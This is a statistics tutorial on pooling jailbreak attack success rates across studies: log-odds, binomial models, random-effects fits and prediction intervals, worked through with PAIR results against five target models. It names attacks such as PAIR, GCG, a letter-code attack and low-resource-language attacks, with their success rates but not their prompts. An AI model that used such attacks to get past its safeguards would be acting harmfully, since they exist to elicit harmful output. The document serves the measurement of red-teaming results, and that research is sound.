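$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval is 78.6% to 95.7% for 45 successes out of 50 and 92.9% to 100% for 50 out of 50. It works well for showing each study's result in a table or plot, but pooling requires a different scale.

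### The log-odds

The standard choice is the log-odds, which has no upper or lower limit. A study's log-odds and its approximate variance are

$$y=\ln\frac{x}{n-x},\qquad v=\frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{n-x}$$

For 45 successes out of 50, *y* is ln(45/5), or 2.20, and *v* is 1/45 + 1/5, or 0.222. The standard error is the square root of *v*, 0.47. The 95% interval for *y* runs from 1.27 to 3.12. Converting those limits back to rates with 1/(1 + e<sup>−*y*</sup>) gives 78.1% to 95.8%, close to the Wilson interval.

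The five failures contribute 0.2 of the 0.222 variance, so the rarer outcome largely determines the precision. An attack that breaks 25 of 50 requests has a variance of 0.08. If the weights are simply 1/*v*, that study counts almost three times as much as the one with 45 of 50, although both used the same number of requests. Lin and Xu (2020) warn in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions* that this link between the estimate and its variance can bias pooled results, especially in small studies.

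If a rate has been corrected for the judge's errors, its variance must include the uncertainty from the human labels. In the earlier example of a judge that reported 30% on 400 requests, the raw counts give a standard error of 0.11 on the log-odds scale, but the corrected interval of 20% to 31% implies about 0.15.

Converting an average log-odds back to a percentage gives a median rate, not a mean. For example, if true rates are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, centered on 90% with a standard deviation of 1.5, the median rate is 90% but the mean is about 83%.

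### Rates of 0% and 100%

The log-odds formula fails if an attack succeeds on every request or none, because it would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Dropping these studies would remove the strongest and weakest results. The usual fix, a continuity correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of successes and failures.

| Result | Log-odds | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.08 |
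| 45 of 50 | 2.20 | 0.22 |
| 49 of 50 | 3.89 | 1.02 |
| 50 of 50, corrected | 4.62 | 2.02 |
| 100 of 100, corrected | 5.30 | 2.01 |
| 520 of 520, corrected | 6.95 | 2.00 |

The last three variances are almost equal, although one study has over ten times as many requests as another. The added 0.5 failures account for nearly all of the variance. The 0.5 is also arbitrary. Adding 0.1 instead would raise the log-odds for 50 of 50 from 4.62 to 6.22.

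A binomial mixed model doesn't need the correction because it works with the counts directly:

$$x_i\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_i,p_i),\qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the true rate in study *i*, *μ* is the average log-odds and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true log-odds across studies. The model calculates how likely each count is under each possible true rate. If the true rate were 99%, the chance of breaking 50 of 50 requests would be 61%, but the chance of breaking 520 of 520 would be only 0.5%. The larger study is therefore much stronger evidence of a rate above 99%.

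Stijnen, Hamza and Ozdemir (2010), in *Random effects meta-analysis of event outcome*, recommend such models because the standard method treats estimated standard errors as known, ignores their correlation with the estimates, needs an arbitrary correction and relies on a poor approximation when events are few. A worked example based on their paper, metafor's *Stijnen et al. (2010)*, uses 18 trials of catheters designed to prevent infection. Six of the trials had no infections in the treated group. The pooled infection rate was 1.4% with corrected log-odds and 0.8% with the binomial model. The two analyses also estimated *τ* by different methods, so the correction may not explain the whole gap.

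The problem also affects low rates above zero. Deeks and colleagues note that standard methods can have difficulty with events whose risk is as high as 1 in 10, and many well-defended models have success rates below that.

The binomial model has drawbacks too. Lin and Xu warn that the software may fail to find a solution with fewer than about ten studies or events. The model needs counts, so it can't directly use a rate corrected for judge errors. It also assumes that requests within a study are independent, which isn't true of near-duplicates. The binomial model is still the better main analysis when most rows have usable counts, with corrected log-odds as a check.

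### The double arcsine

Some meta-analyses use the Freeman–Tukey double arcsine instead:

$$\theta=\frac12\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x}{n+1}}+\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{x+1}{n+1}}\right)$$

The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation has a variance of about 1/(4*n* + 2), which depends only on the number of requests, *n*, and it works for rates of 0% and 100% without a correction. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) used this transformation because many of the accuracies it pooled were close to 100%.

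Converting the pooled value back to a percentage is a problem because it requires a sample size, which a pooled value doesn't have. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis*, pooled five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal. When they used the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, the conventional choice, the pooled rate was exactly zero, with an interval from zero to zero. The binomial model gave 1.95 cases per 1,000 people. Pooling on the log-odds scale also did badly, giving 4.27 per 1,000 in the random-effects analysis, because it treated two tiny studies with one case each as more precise than they were.

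*Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) replaces the harmonic mean with a number based on the variance of the pooled estimate. But Röver and Friede (2022) argue in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* that no choice of sample size can solve the problem, because the transformation puts studies of different sizes on different scales. In one of their examples, 32 cases among 16,557 people is a higher rate than 1 among 676, but has a lower transformed value. In another, four studies that all found exactly 10% can produce a confidence interval that excludes 10%.

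Sample sizes differ far more in these examples than in most jailbreak tests. The double arcsine converts a 90% rate to 1.237 with 50 requests and 1.248 with 520, a small gap compared with the smaller study's standard error of 0.07. It would therefore often do little harm here, but there is no good reason to prefer it. If the binomial model fails to converge, the plain arcsine, arcsin √(*x*/*n*), is an alternative that also handles 0% and 100% and converts back to a rate without a sample size.

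### Rates that share requests

Standard pooling formulas treat every rate as independent. *Meta-regression with Dependent Effect Size Estimates* (Hedges, 2010) distinguishes two ways this assumption can fail. The sampling errors can be correlated because several estimates use the same sample, or the true values can be correlated because the same team produced the estimates. A jailbreak paper that tests ten attacks on the same 50 requests usually has both problems. If the requests happen to be easy, all ten rates will be too high, and the team's choice of judge and target also affects all ten.

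Suppose each of the ten rates has a standard error of 0.47 on the log-odds scale. If their errors were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.47/√10, or 0.15. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of an average of *k* rates is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.35, and the ten rates contain about as much information as two independent ones.

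There are three common ways to deal with this:

| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One rate per study | Standard formulas apply | Discards data, and the choice of rate can bias the result |
| Three-level model | Separates variation between studies from variation within them | The basic version treats sampling errors as independent |
| Robust variance estimation | Gives valid standard errors without knowing the correlations | Needs many studies and does not by itself describe the spread of true rates |

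Reviewers can reasonably use one rate per study if they fix the rule for choosing it before they see the results. Otherwise they may pick each paper's headline number. Cochrane's standards for medical reviews reject both arbitrary omission, which lowers precision, and double-counting, which artificially raises it.

The three-level model writes rate *i* from study *j* as

$$y_{ij}=\mu+u_j+v_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

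where *u<sub>j</sub>* is what all true rates in a study have in common, *v<sub>ij</sub>* is what distinguishes one true rate from the others in the study, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is sampling error.

Robust variance estimation measures how far each study's rates fall from the fitted average and multiplies these distances together within the study. Each product is a crude estimate of the study's variances and correlations, but their average is accurate given enough studies. In simulations, *Robust variance estimation in meta-regression with dependent effect size estimates* (Hedges, Tipton and Johnson, 2010) got accurate results with as few as 20 to 40 studies. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2014) proposes corrections for smaller collections. The size of a collection is its number of studies, so 100 rates from six papers are still a small collection.

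*Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021) combines the two methods by adding an assumed correlation between sampling errors to the three-level model, then calculating robust standard errors in case the assumption is wrong. This combination is the best choice for a reference distribution, which needs both the average and the spread of true rates. The analyst should try several correlations, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and check whether the results change. If a paper publishes its results for individual requests, resampling those requests gives a direct estimate of the correlation.

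None of these methods accounts for different papers using the same requests. Pustejovsky and Tipton assume that estimates from different studies are uncorrelated, but two papers that both use AdvBench share any chance error from its choice of requests. Adding more AdvBench papers doesn't average that error away. An extra random effect for the request set would help if the collection covered many sets, but a collection like the one Fang and colleagues reproduced, with only AdvBench and JailbreakBench, has too few.

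The alternative is to analyze each request set separately and limit the conclusion to that set. If every paper tested all 520 AdvBench requests, the choice of requests then adds no error, and the usual formula, if anything, overestimates the variance.

### Selective reporting

Researchers who propose an attack have a reason to report its best configuration. Even if nine configurations all had a true success rate of 50% and each was tested on 100 requests, the highest observed rate would average about 57%, assuming independent errors.

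In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, published in May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose two measures to report alongside the best rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests for which at least one variant works.

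PAIR was run on Mistral-7B with three prompt templates and one, two or three rounds of refinement, using 100 HarmBench requests. The best of the nine configurations succeeded on 69% of the requests, and the mean success rate across all nine was 39.7%, so the VSM was (69 − 39.7)/69, or 0.425. Union Coverage was 88%.

Most of that 0.425 comes from the number of rounds. With three rounds, the templates scored 53%, 55% and 69%, which gives a VSM of 0.145. A VSM calculated across different numbers of attempts therefore mixes the effect of the template with the effect of extra attempts, and the 0.145 better describes how much the template matters.

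The measure also depends on which variants the authors include. Their second attack teaches the target a letter code, then sends the request in it. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 configurations scored 81%, the VSM was 0.803 and Union Coverage was 100%. But 15 of the 36 never worked. The best configuration was one of six in which the code leaves every letter unchanged, so the request arrives in plain text. For those six alone, the VSM is 0.19. The 81% should also be reported with a baseline rate.

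Union Coverage is a best-of-many rate and should not share a column with rates for single configurations. The most useful data to extract are the rates for every configuration, which a three-level model can use. If a paper gives only the best rate, the row should label it as the best and include the number of configurations the authors tried.

Researchers who propose a defense have the opposite incentive, because weak attacks make it look good. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, note that most of the input-side defenses they discuss were developed and tested against automated attacks such as GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, not against fluent role-play or hypothetical scenarios. A low rate in such a paper may apply only to the attacks the defense was designed to stop. The sheet should also record whether the paper proposes the attack, proposes a defense or compares methods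 that others developed.

### Why funnel plots are weak evidence here

Reviewers often use a funnel plot to look for missing studies. The plot shows each study's estimate against its standard error, and it looks lopsided if small studies with unimpressive results are missing.

Log-odds can produce a lopsided funnel plot even when no study is missing. With 100 requests, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.20 for a rate of 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 1.01 for 99%. If most attacks succeed more than half the time, the highest rates will have the largest standard errors, a pattern reviewers would read as a sign of missing studies.

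Plotting arcsine-transformed rates against the number of requests removes this built-in link, but many papers use the same few sizes, such as 50, 100 or 520 requests, so the plot has little range on that axis. Differences between setups can also be much larger than sampling error and hide any funnel shape. And a single success rate has no natural "no effect" value, so there is no obvious threshold a result must pass to be published.

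Even a reliable sign that results are missing would not show how much their absence changes the pooled rate. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool for assessing the risk of bias from missing results, because earlier methods addressed only whether results were missing. For jailbreaks, a more direct check is to compare an attack's rate in the paper that introduced it with its rate in later papers by other teams that used the same target, requests, budget and judge. If the original rates are consistently higher, selective reporting is a likely reason, although the later teams may also have run the attack less well.

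## Fit the random-effects model and compute the prediction interval

A random-effects model uses a table of log-odds and their variances to estimate the average rate and how much the true rates differ. An analyst can use these two estimates to calculate a prediction interval, the range meant to contain the next true rate.

The worked example uses PAIR, one of the attacks that He and colleagues compared. They ran it against five targets with the same 200 HarmBench requests, the same judge and a limit of 100 calls to the target per request. Only the target changes, so the example avoids most of the comparability problems covered so far.

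| Target | Successes out of 200 | Rate | Log-odds *y* | Variance *v* | Weight 1/*v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 159 | 79.5% | 1.355 | 0.0307 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 149 | 74.5% | 1.072 | 0.0263 | 38.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | 41.0% | −0.364 | 0.0207 | 48.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61 | 30.5% | −0.824 | 0.0236 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o | 157 | 78.5% | 1.295 | 0.0296 | 33.8 |

All five rates are far from 0% and 100%, so ordinary log-odds are accurate enough and the binomial model isn't needed. The "studies" in this meta-analysis are the five targets, so *k* = 5.

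### One true rate or many

The simplest way to pool the five results is the common-effect model, also called the fixed-effect model. It assumes that every target has the same true log-odds *μ* and that the observed values differ only through sampling error:

$$y_i=\mu+e_i,\qquad e_i\sim N(0,v_i)$$

The best estimate of *μ* is then the average of the log-odds with weights *w<sub>i</sub>* = 1/*v<sub>i</sub>*:

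$$\bar y=\frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}$$

PAIR's pooled log-odds is 76.1/195.1, or 0.390, which converts to a success rate of 59.6%. The standard error is 1/√195.1, or 0.072, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 63%. None of the five observed rates falls inside that interval, because the model treats the 1,000 tests as repeated measurements of a single rate, and PAIR's rate clearly varies across the five evaluations.

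The random-effects model adds a term for real differences between targets:

$$y_i=\mu+u_i+e_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad e_i\sim N(0,v_i)$$

Here *μ* + *u<sub>i</sub>* is the true log-odds for target *i*, and *μ* and *τ* are again the average and standard deviation of these values. If *τ* is zero, the model becomes the common-effect model.

People often use the common-effect model when it doesn't fit. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, looked at 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used random effects. They found potentially moderate or large heterogeneity in 26 of them, none of which included a reason for the choice of model. Using a common-effect model despite heterogeneity makes the confidence interval too narrow and suggests that a single true value exists.

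### Estimate the spread

The first step is to measure how far the observed log-odds lie from their weighted average, relative to their sampling errors. The usual statistic is Cochran's *Q*:

$$Q=\sum w_i\,(y_i-\bar y)^2$$

The five targets contribute 30.4, 17.7, 27.5, 62.4 and 27.6 to *Q*, for a total of 165.6. If all targets had the same true rate, *Q* would average about *k* − 1, or 4, and would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the differences between targets.

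A significance test on *Q* adds little, though. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) argues that the test answers an unimportant question, because studies that differ in design almost always differ in their true effects. The important question is how large those differences are. With few studies, the test can also easily miss real heterogeneity.

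DerSimonian and Laird, in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials* (1986), turned *Q* into an estimate of *τ*². They worked out what *Q* would be on average for a given *τ*², set that equal to the observed *Q*, and solved for *τ*²:

$$\hat\tau^2=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}\right\}$$

The numerator is the part of *Q* that sampling error doesn't explain, and the denominator converts it into squared log-odds. For PAIR, the weights sum to 195.12 and their squares to 7,783, so the denominator is 195.12 − 39.89, or 155.23. The estimate of *τ*² is 161.6/155.2 = 1.04, and *τ* is its square root, 1.02.

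A *τ* of 1.02 means that a target one standard deviation above the average has e<sup>1.02</sup>, or about 2.8, times the average odds of being broken. Starting from a rate of 62%, one standard deviation up is 82% and one down is 37%. If the true log-odds are normally distributed, about two thirds of targets have true rates between 37% and 82%.

### Recalculate the average

Each target's weight must now reflect both sources of variation:

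$$w_i^*=\frac{1}{v_i+\hat\tau^2},\qquad \hat\mu=\frac{\sum w_i^* y_i}{\sum w_i^*},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^*}}$$

The sampling variances are between 0.02 and 0.03 and *τ*² is 1.04, so the random-effects weights are almost equal, at about 20% per target. Under the common-effect model, gpt-oss-20b had 25% and Llama-3.1-8B had 17%, only because gpt-oss-20b's rate is closer to 50%.

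The new weights sum to 4.684, which gives an average log-odds of 0.504 and a standard error of 0.462, more than six times the common-effect standard error. The data include 1,000 tests but only five targets, and the number of targets matters much more than the number of tests when estimating how PAIR does on an average target.

A log-odds of 0.504 corresponds to a rate of 62%, which is the model's estimate of the median true rate. The model's estimate of the mean is about 60%, close to the plain average of the five observed rates, 60.8%. Researchers should state whether they report the median or the mean.

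### Why I² does not measure the spread

Most meta-analyses report heterogeneity as *I*², the estimated share of the observed variation that isn't sampling error:

$$I^2=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right\}$$

For PAIR, it is 161.6/165.6, or 97.6%. The true rates vary a lot in this case, but the 97.6% doesn't show that, although readers tend to take such a number to mean enormous variation.

*Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a treatment that improves a score by 50 points on average. Its effect might range from 40 to 60 points across populations, or from 10 to 90, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use it. An *I*² of 50% is compatible with both ranges.

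The reason is that *I*² is a ratio. If *σ*² is a typical sampling variance, then

$$I^2\approx\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Testing more requests reduces *σ*², which raises *I*² even if the targets stay the same. In the table, *τ* stays at 1.02 and only the number of requests per target changes.

| Requests per target | Typical sampling variance | *τ* | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.258 | 1.02 | 80% |
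| 50 | 0.103 | 1.02 | 91% |
| 200 | 0.026 | 1.02 | 97.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | 1.02 | 99.8% |

Two attacks can also have similar *I*² values when their true success rates vary by very different amounts across targets. Suppose another attack has the same median of 62% but a *τ* of only 0.1, and someone tests it with 5,000 requests per target. Its *I*² is about 92%, almost the same as PAIR's would be with 50 requests. But 95% of targets have true rates between 58% and 67% for this attack, compared with 18% to 92% for PAIR.

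Attack success rates are single proportions, like disease prevalence, and *I*² is usually very high for such data. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2026) cites an overview of 134 meta-analyses of disease prevalence in which the median *I*² was 96.9%. The popular labels of 25% for low, 50% for moderate and 75% for high heterogeneity came from work on randomized trials. Almost any collection of jailbreak rates would count as "high" by that standard, so the label doesn't help distinguish one collection from another.

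*I*² is still useful for the narrower purpose of judging whether larger tests would bring the results closer together, and at 97.6% they would not. von Hippel (2015), in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, warns that the estimate can be quite inaccurate when there are few studies. A report on jailbreak rates should therefore give *τ* first, both on the log-odds scale and as a range of rates.

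With five targets, *τ* is uncertain. One way to get an interval for it is the Q-profile method, which recalculates *Q* with the random-effects weights for many possible values of *τ*² and keeps those for which *Q* is neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. For PAIR, the 95% interval for *τ* is about 0.6 to 2.9. At the lower end, 95% of targets would have rates between roughly 34% and 84%, while at the upper end rates could fall almost anywhere from 0% to 100%.

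### The interval for the average

The traditional 95% confidence interval for *μ* is *μ̂* ± 1.96 · SE, which for PAIR gives 40% to 80%. This is too narrow because it treats the estimate of *τ*² as the true value. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014) note in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* that this approach often produces the wrong rate of false positives. They recommend the method in their title instead, usually shortened to Hartung-Knapp.

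The Hartung-Knapp method changes two things. It calculates the standard error from how much the observed values actually vary around the average, and it replaces 1.96 with a value from the *t*-distribution, which has wider tails when there are few studies:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{HK}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum w_i^*(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{(k-1)\sum w_i^*}},\qquad \hat\mu\pm t_{k-1}\,\mathrm{SE}_{HK}$$

van Aert and Jackson (2019), in *A new justification of the Hartung-Knapp method for random-effects meta-analysis*, show that this is the same as fitting a weighted regression with no predictors. In that regression, the weights only have to be right relative to each other, because the data set the overall scale.

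For PAIR, the sum in the numerator is 3.927, so the standard error is √(3.927 / (4 × 4.684)), or 0.458. The 97.5th percentile of the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom is 2.776. The interval is 0.504 ± 1.271, or −0.767 to 1.775, which converts to a range of 32% to 86%.

The Hartung-Knapp standard error is slightly smaller than the ordinary 0.462, so the extra width comes entirely from the *t*-distribution. In other data sets, the Hartung-Knapp standard error can be much too small because a few studies happen to agree closely. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version that never lets it fall below the ordinary one. Using the modified version for PAIR would move the limits by less than one percentage point. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung-Knapp modification for random-effects meta-analysis*,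 accept the Hartung-Knapp method as a replacement for the standard one, but advise analysts to also report more conventional results as a check.

The 32% to 86% interval estimates the success rate on the average target. It does not mean that 95% of targets have rates in that range, and it would shrink toward a single point if He and colleagues tested PAIR on hundreds of similar targets. Readers often confuse an interval for the average with the range across targets. Riley and colleagues also checked 44 Cochrane reviews that reported random-effects results, and none correctly described the pooled value as an average of differing effects.

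Higgins and colleagues used an example to show that two sets of studies can have the same average and the same confidence interval even when one has far more heterogeneity. The first set was eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, with no detectable heterogeneity. The second was 80 invented studies with wildly different results. They chose the numbers so that the precision gained from the extra studies cancelled the precision lost to heterogeneity. A doctor could expect similar results everywhere in the first case, but the results in the second varied so much that almost any outcome was possible.

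### The interval for the next target

Judging whether a new model's rate is unusual requires a range for individual targets. A new target's true log-odds differ from the true average with variance *τ*², and the estimated average differs from the true average with variance SE². If these two differences are independent, the new target's true log-odds differ from the estimated average with variance *τ*² + SE².

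The remaining problem is that *τ*² is an estimate. Higgins and colleagues again use a *t*-distribution to allow for this, which gives

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

For PAIR, the square root is √(1.041 + 0.213), or 1.120. With three degrees of freedom, *t* is 3.182, so the margin is 3.565. The prediction interval runs from −3.061 to 4.069 on the log-odds scale, or from 4.5% to 98%.

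The choice of *k* − 2 has no exact derivation. Higgins and colleagues call it a compromise among earlier suggestions, which ranged from *k* − 4 to *k* − 1, and *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* (2018) describes it as an ad hoc modification. With *k* − 1, *t* is 2.776 and the interval is 7% to 97%. With 1.96, which would be correct if *τ* were known, the interval is 16% to 94%. Researchers should report which version they used, since the lower limit with 1.96 is more than three times the lower limit with *k* − 2.

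| Interval | Log-odds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average, common-effect model | 0.25 to 0.53 | 56% to 63% |
| Average, random effects with 1.96 | −0.40 to 1.41 | 40% to 80% |
| Average, Hartung-Knapp | −0.77 to 1.78 | 32% to 86% |
| Next target, *k* − 1 | −2.61 to 3.61 | 7% to 97% |
| Next target, *k* − 2 | −3.06 to 4.07 | 4.5% to 98% |

The prediction interval is much wider than the range of the observed rates, 30.5% to 79.5%, because five targets are unlikely to include the extremes. If a sixth target comes from the same population and gets the same test, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, so it has a two in six chance of falling outside the range of the first five. The observed range is therefore only a 67% prediction interval. Getting to 95% requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, here that it is normal on the log-odds scale.

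Adding targets would narrow the prediction interval only up to a point. The next table keeps the estimates of *μ* and *τ* fixed as the number of targets grows.

| Targets | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% to 86% | 4.5% to 98% |
| 20 | 51% to 73% | 16% to 94% |
| 100 | 57% to 67% | 18% to 93% |

Going from five targets to 20 removes most of the prediction interval's width that comes from having little data. The remaining width reflects real variation between targets, which more testing cannot remove.

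The interval can be narrower than this, even with only five targets. Another attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 97% to 99.5% of the same requests against the same five targets. The same formulas give a *τ* of 0.42 and a prediction interval of about 92% to 99.8%. These figures are rough, because the attack failed on only one to six requests per target and the binomial model would be more suitable. Even so, a newly reported rate of 85% would be ordinary for PAIR but surprisingly low for ReNeLLM.

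The prediction interval is for a true rate. A published rate also has sampling error, so comparing the two requires adding the new study's sampling variance under the square root. For a test of PAIR with 50 requests, this widens the interval only slightly, to about 4–98.5%. The added variance would matter more for an attack with a small *τ*.

### Which targets the interval describes

"The next target" means another target of the same kind, so the interval depends on what counts as the same kind. DerSimonian and Laird describe the studies as a sample from a population of possible studies. He and colleagues used a convenience sample of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta and three models from OpenAI, rather than drawing targets at random from a list. All five had been out for at least a year by late 2026. The calculation doesn't support applying the interval to a newer model from a different developer.

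Higgins and colleagues ask that studies be exchangeable, but don't think they need to be randomly sampled. Studies are exchangeable if, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher value from one than from another. If a known feature is likely to affect the results, the model should include it as a predictor.

PAIR's results make exchangeability doubtful. The two gpt-oss models, which reason before they answer, have rates of 41.0% and 30.5%, while the other three are between 74.5% and 79.5%. An analyst who expected reasoning models to resist PAIR better should not have treated all five as exchangeable. The pooled rate of 62% falls between the two groups and is not close to any model's rate. Still, a split noticed after seeing only five results could be a coincidence, and we can't tell from two models in one family whether reasoning is the cause.

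All five rates also come from the same 200 requests, so their sampling errors are probably correlated. This has little effect on the arithmetic, because sampling error is a small part of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would rise from 0.462 to about 0.473. More importantly, the result applies only to these requests. The interval doesn't allow for a different request set, judge or attempt budget, so it is too narrow for a rate from a paper that also changed those.

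He and colleagues also ran PAIR with Mistral-7B instead of Qwen2.5-7B as the helper model, keeping everything else the same. With the targets in the same order as before, the rates were 86.0%, 85.0%, 52.0%, 27.5% and 76.5%. For these rates, the formulas give a pooled rate of 68%, a *τ* of 1.17 and a prediction interval of 3.5% to 99%. The new helper raised the rate against gpt-oss-20b by 11 points and lowered it slightly against gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o. Counting these five rates and the first five as ten studies would be wrong, because both sets use the same targets and requests.

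### Other ways to estimate τ

DerSimonian and Laird's formula needs no special software, which helped make it the default for decades. Its main weakness is that *Q* uses the common-effect weights, which are only right if *τ* is zero. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026) warns that the method tends to underestimate *τ*² when there are fewer than about ten studies or when heterogeneity is substantial. A collection of jailbreak rates will often have both few studies and substantial heterogeneity.

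Most statisticians now prefer restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood estimates *μ* and *τ*² as the values that make the data most probable, but it tends to make *τ*² too small because the estimated average is always closer to the data than the true average is. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* does for an ordinary variance. It also updates the weights as the estimate of *τ*² changes, so a computer has to repeat the calculation until the result stops changing.

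For nine trials of steroids for alcoholic hepatitis, DerSimonian and Laird estimated the variance between trials as 0.0112 with maximum likelihood, 0.0176 with REML and 0.0208 with their own formula. For PAIR, REML gives a *τ*² of 1.02 instead of 1.04, and the prediction interval hardly changes. The two methods agree closely here because the five sampling variances are similar. They can differ much more when a collection mixes tests of 50 and 520 requests, which is common for AdvBench.

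REML still gives a single estimate of *τ*², which could be far off with only five targets. A Bayesian analysis instead starts with a prior distribution for *τ*, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and then updates that distribution with the data. The prediction interval averages over all values of *τ* that remain plausible, so it doesn't need an adjustment like *k* − 2. Higgins and colleagues see this as the approach's main advantage, especially with few studies. They suggest that analysts with only two to four studies base the prior on the heterogeneity found in similar meta-analyses. They also ask whether so few studies are worth pooling, since listing the individual results may be more informative.

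The disadvantage is that the prior can affect the result. In an example with 14 psychology studies, Higgins and colleagues got a prediction interval of −0.12 to 0.84 when they treated all values of *τ* as equally plausible. With another common prior, it was −0.008 to 0.73, almost the same as the interval from the formula.

The effect is larger with PAIR's five targets. A prior that treats all values of *τ* as equally plausible gives a prediction interval of about 3% to 99%. A half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which gives *τ* only a 5% chance of exceeding 2, narrows the interval to about 11% to 96%. Nobody has yet collected enough jailbreak meta-analyses to say which prior is closer to the truth, so an analyst who uses one should choose it before seeing the rates and show the interval under at least one alternative.

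## Decide whether the prediction interval can serve as a reference distribution

The formula behind PAIR's prediction interval of 4.5% to 98% produces an interval from any five rates, but judging a new result against such an interval makes sense only if five conditions hold. The old rates must come from a definable population of setups. The new study must be exchangeable with the old ones. There must be enough old studies, and the assumed distribution must have roughly the right shape. The published results must not have been selected for being high or low.

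### A population that someone could define

Higgins and colleagues call the population behind a random-effects model imaginary, but the idea lets an analyst extend a conclusion beyond the studies at hand. Real studies are not random draws from this population, because researchers design each study in response to earlier ones. Jailbreak researchers do the same when they design a new attack to address the weaknesses of an old one.

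For jailbreaks, it is unclear even whether the population should consist of attacks or of configurations of attacks. The two populations would have different distributions of success rates. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* treats an attack as a family of configurations and notes that new papers often compare against only one configuration of each older attack.

The average success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. When Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks against GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, but the three attacks that hide the request in a formal structure, such as code or a database query, averaged 65.2%. If a third of the attacks had been of this kind, the overall average would have been about 39%. Nobody can say which mix is right because there is no complete list of attacks to sample from.

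A narrow population is easier to define. A reader can decide whether a new result belongs to "PAIR with this helper model, these requests, this judge and 100 calls, against chat models from large developers", but "published jailbreak results" is too vague for that.

### Whether the new study is exchangeable

Two papers that use different judges are usually not exchangeable. For the low-resource-language attack, Nguyen and colleagues found a success rate of 96.0% with one evaluator and 2.7% with another, a gap of 6.8 on the log-odds scale. That is more than six times the standard deviation of PAIR's true rates across targets.

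Adding the judge to the model as a predictor can help, but a few studies provide little data for estimating its effect.

Higgins and colleagues distinguish diversity, which is variation in what the studies examined, such as different targets, from bias, which is variation in how well researchers carried the studies out, such as a judge that counts refusals as successes. An ordinary random-effects model adds the two together. An interval fitted to published jailbreak rates therefore predicts, at best, what the next paper will report. It doesn't predict how often the next target will give harmful answers unless the analyst first corrects the rates for judge errors.

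### How many studies are enough

A prediction interval's coverage is the share of the population's true rates that fall inside it. Statisticians measure coverage by simulation. They invent a population with a known average and spread, draw a few studies from it, calculate the interval, and check how much of the population falls inside.

In *Random effects meta‐analysis*, Partlett and Riley (2016) simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios. The table shows the average coverage of the prediction interval with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which should be 95%.

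| Variance of true effects relative to sampling variance | Study sizes | 5 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | Equal | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 10 times as large | Mixed | 92.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| The same | Equal | 92.8% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| The same | One study 10 times larger | 87.2% | 88.1% | 94.5% |

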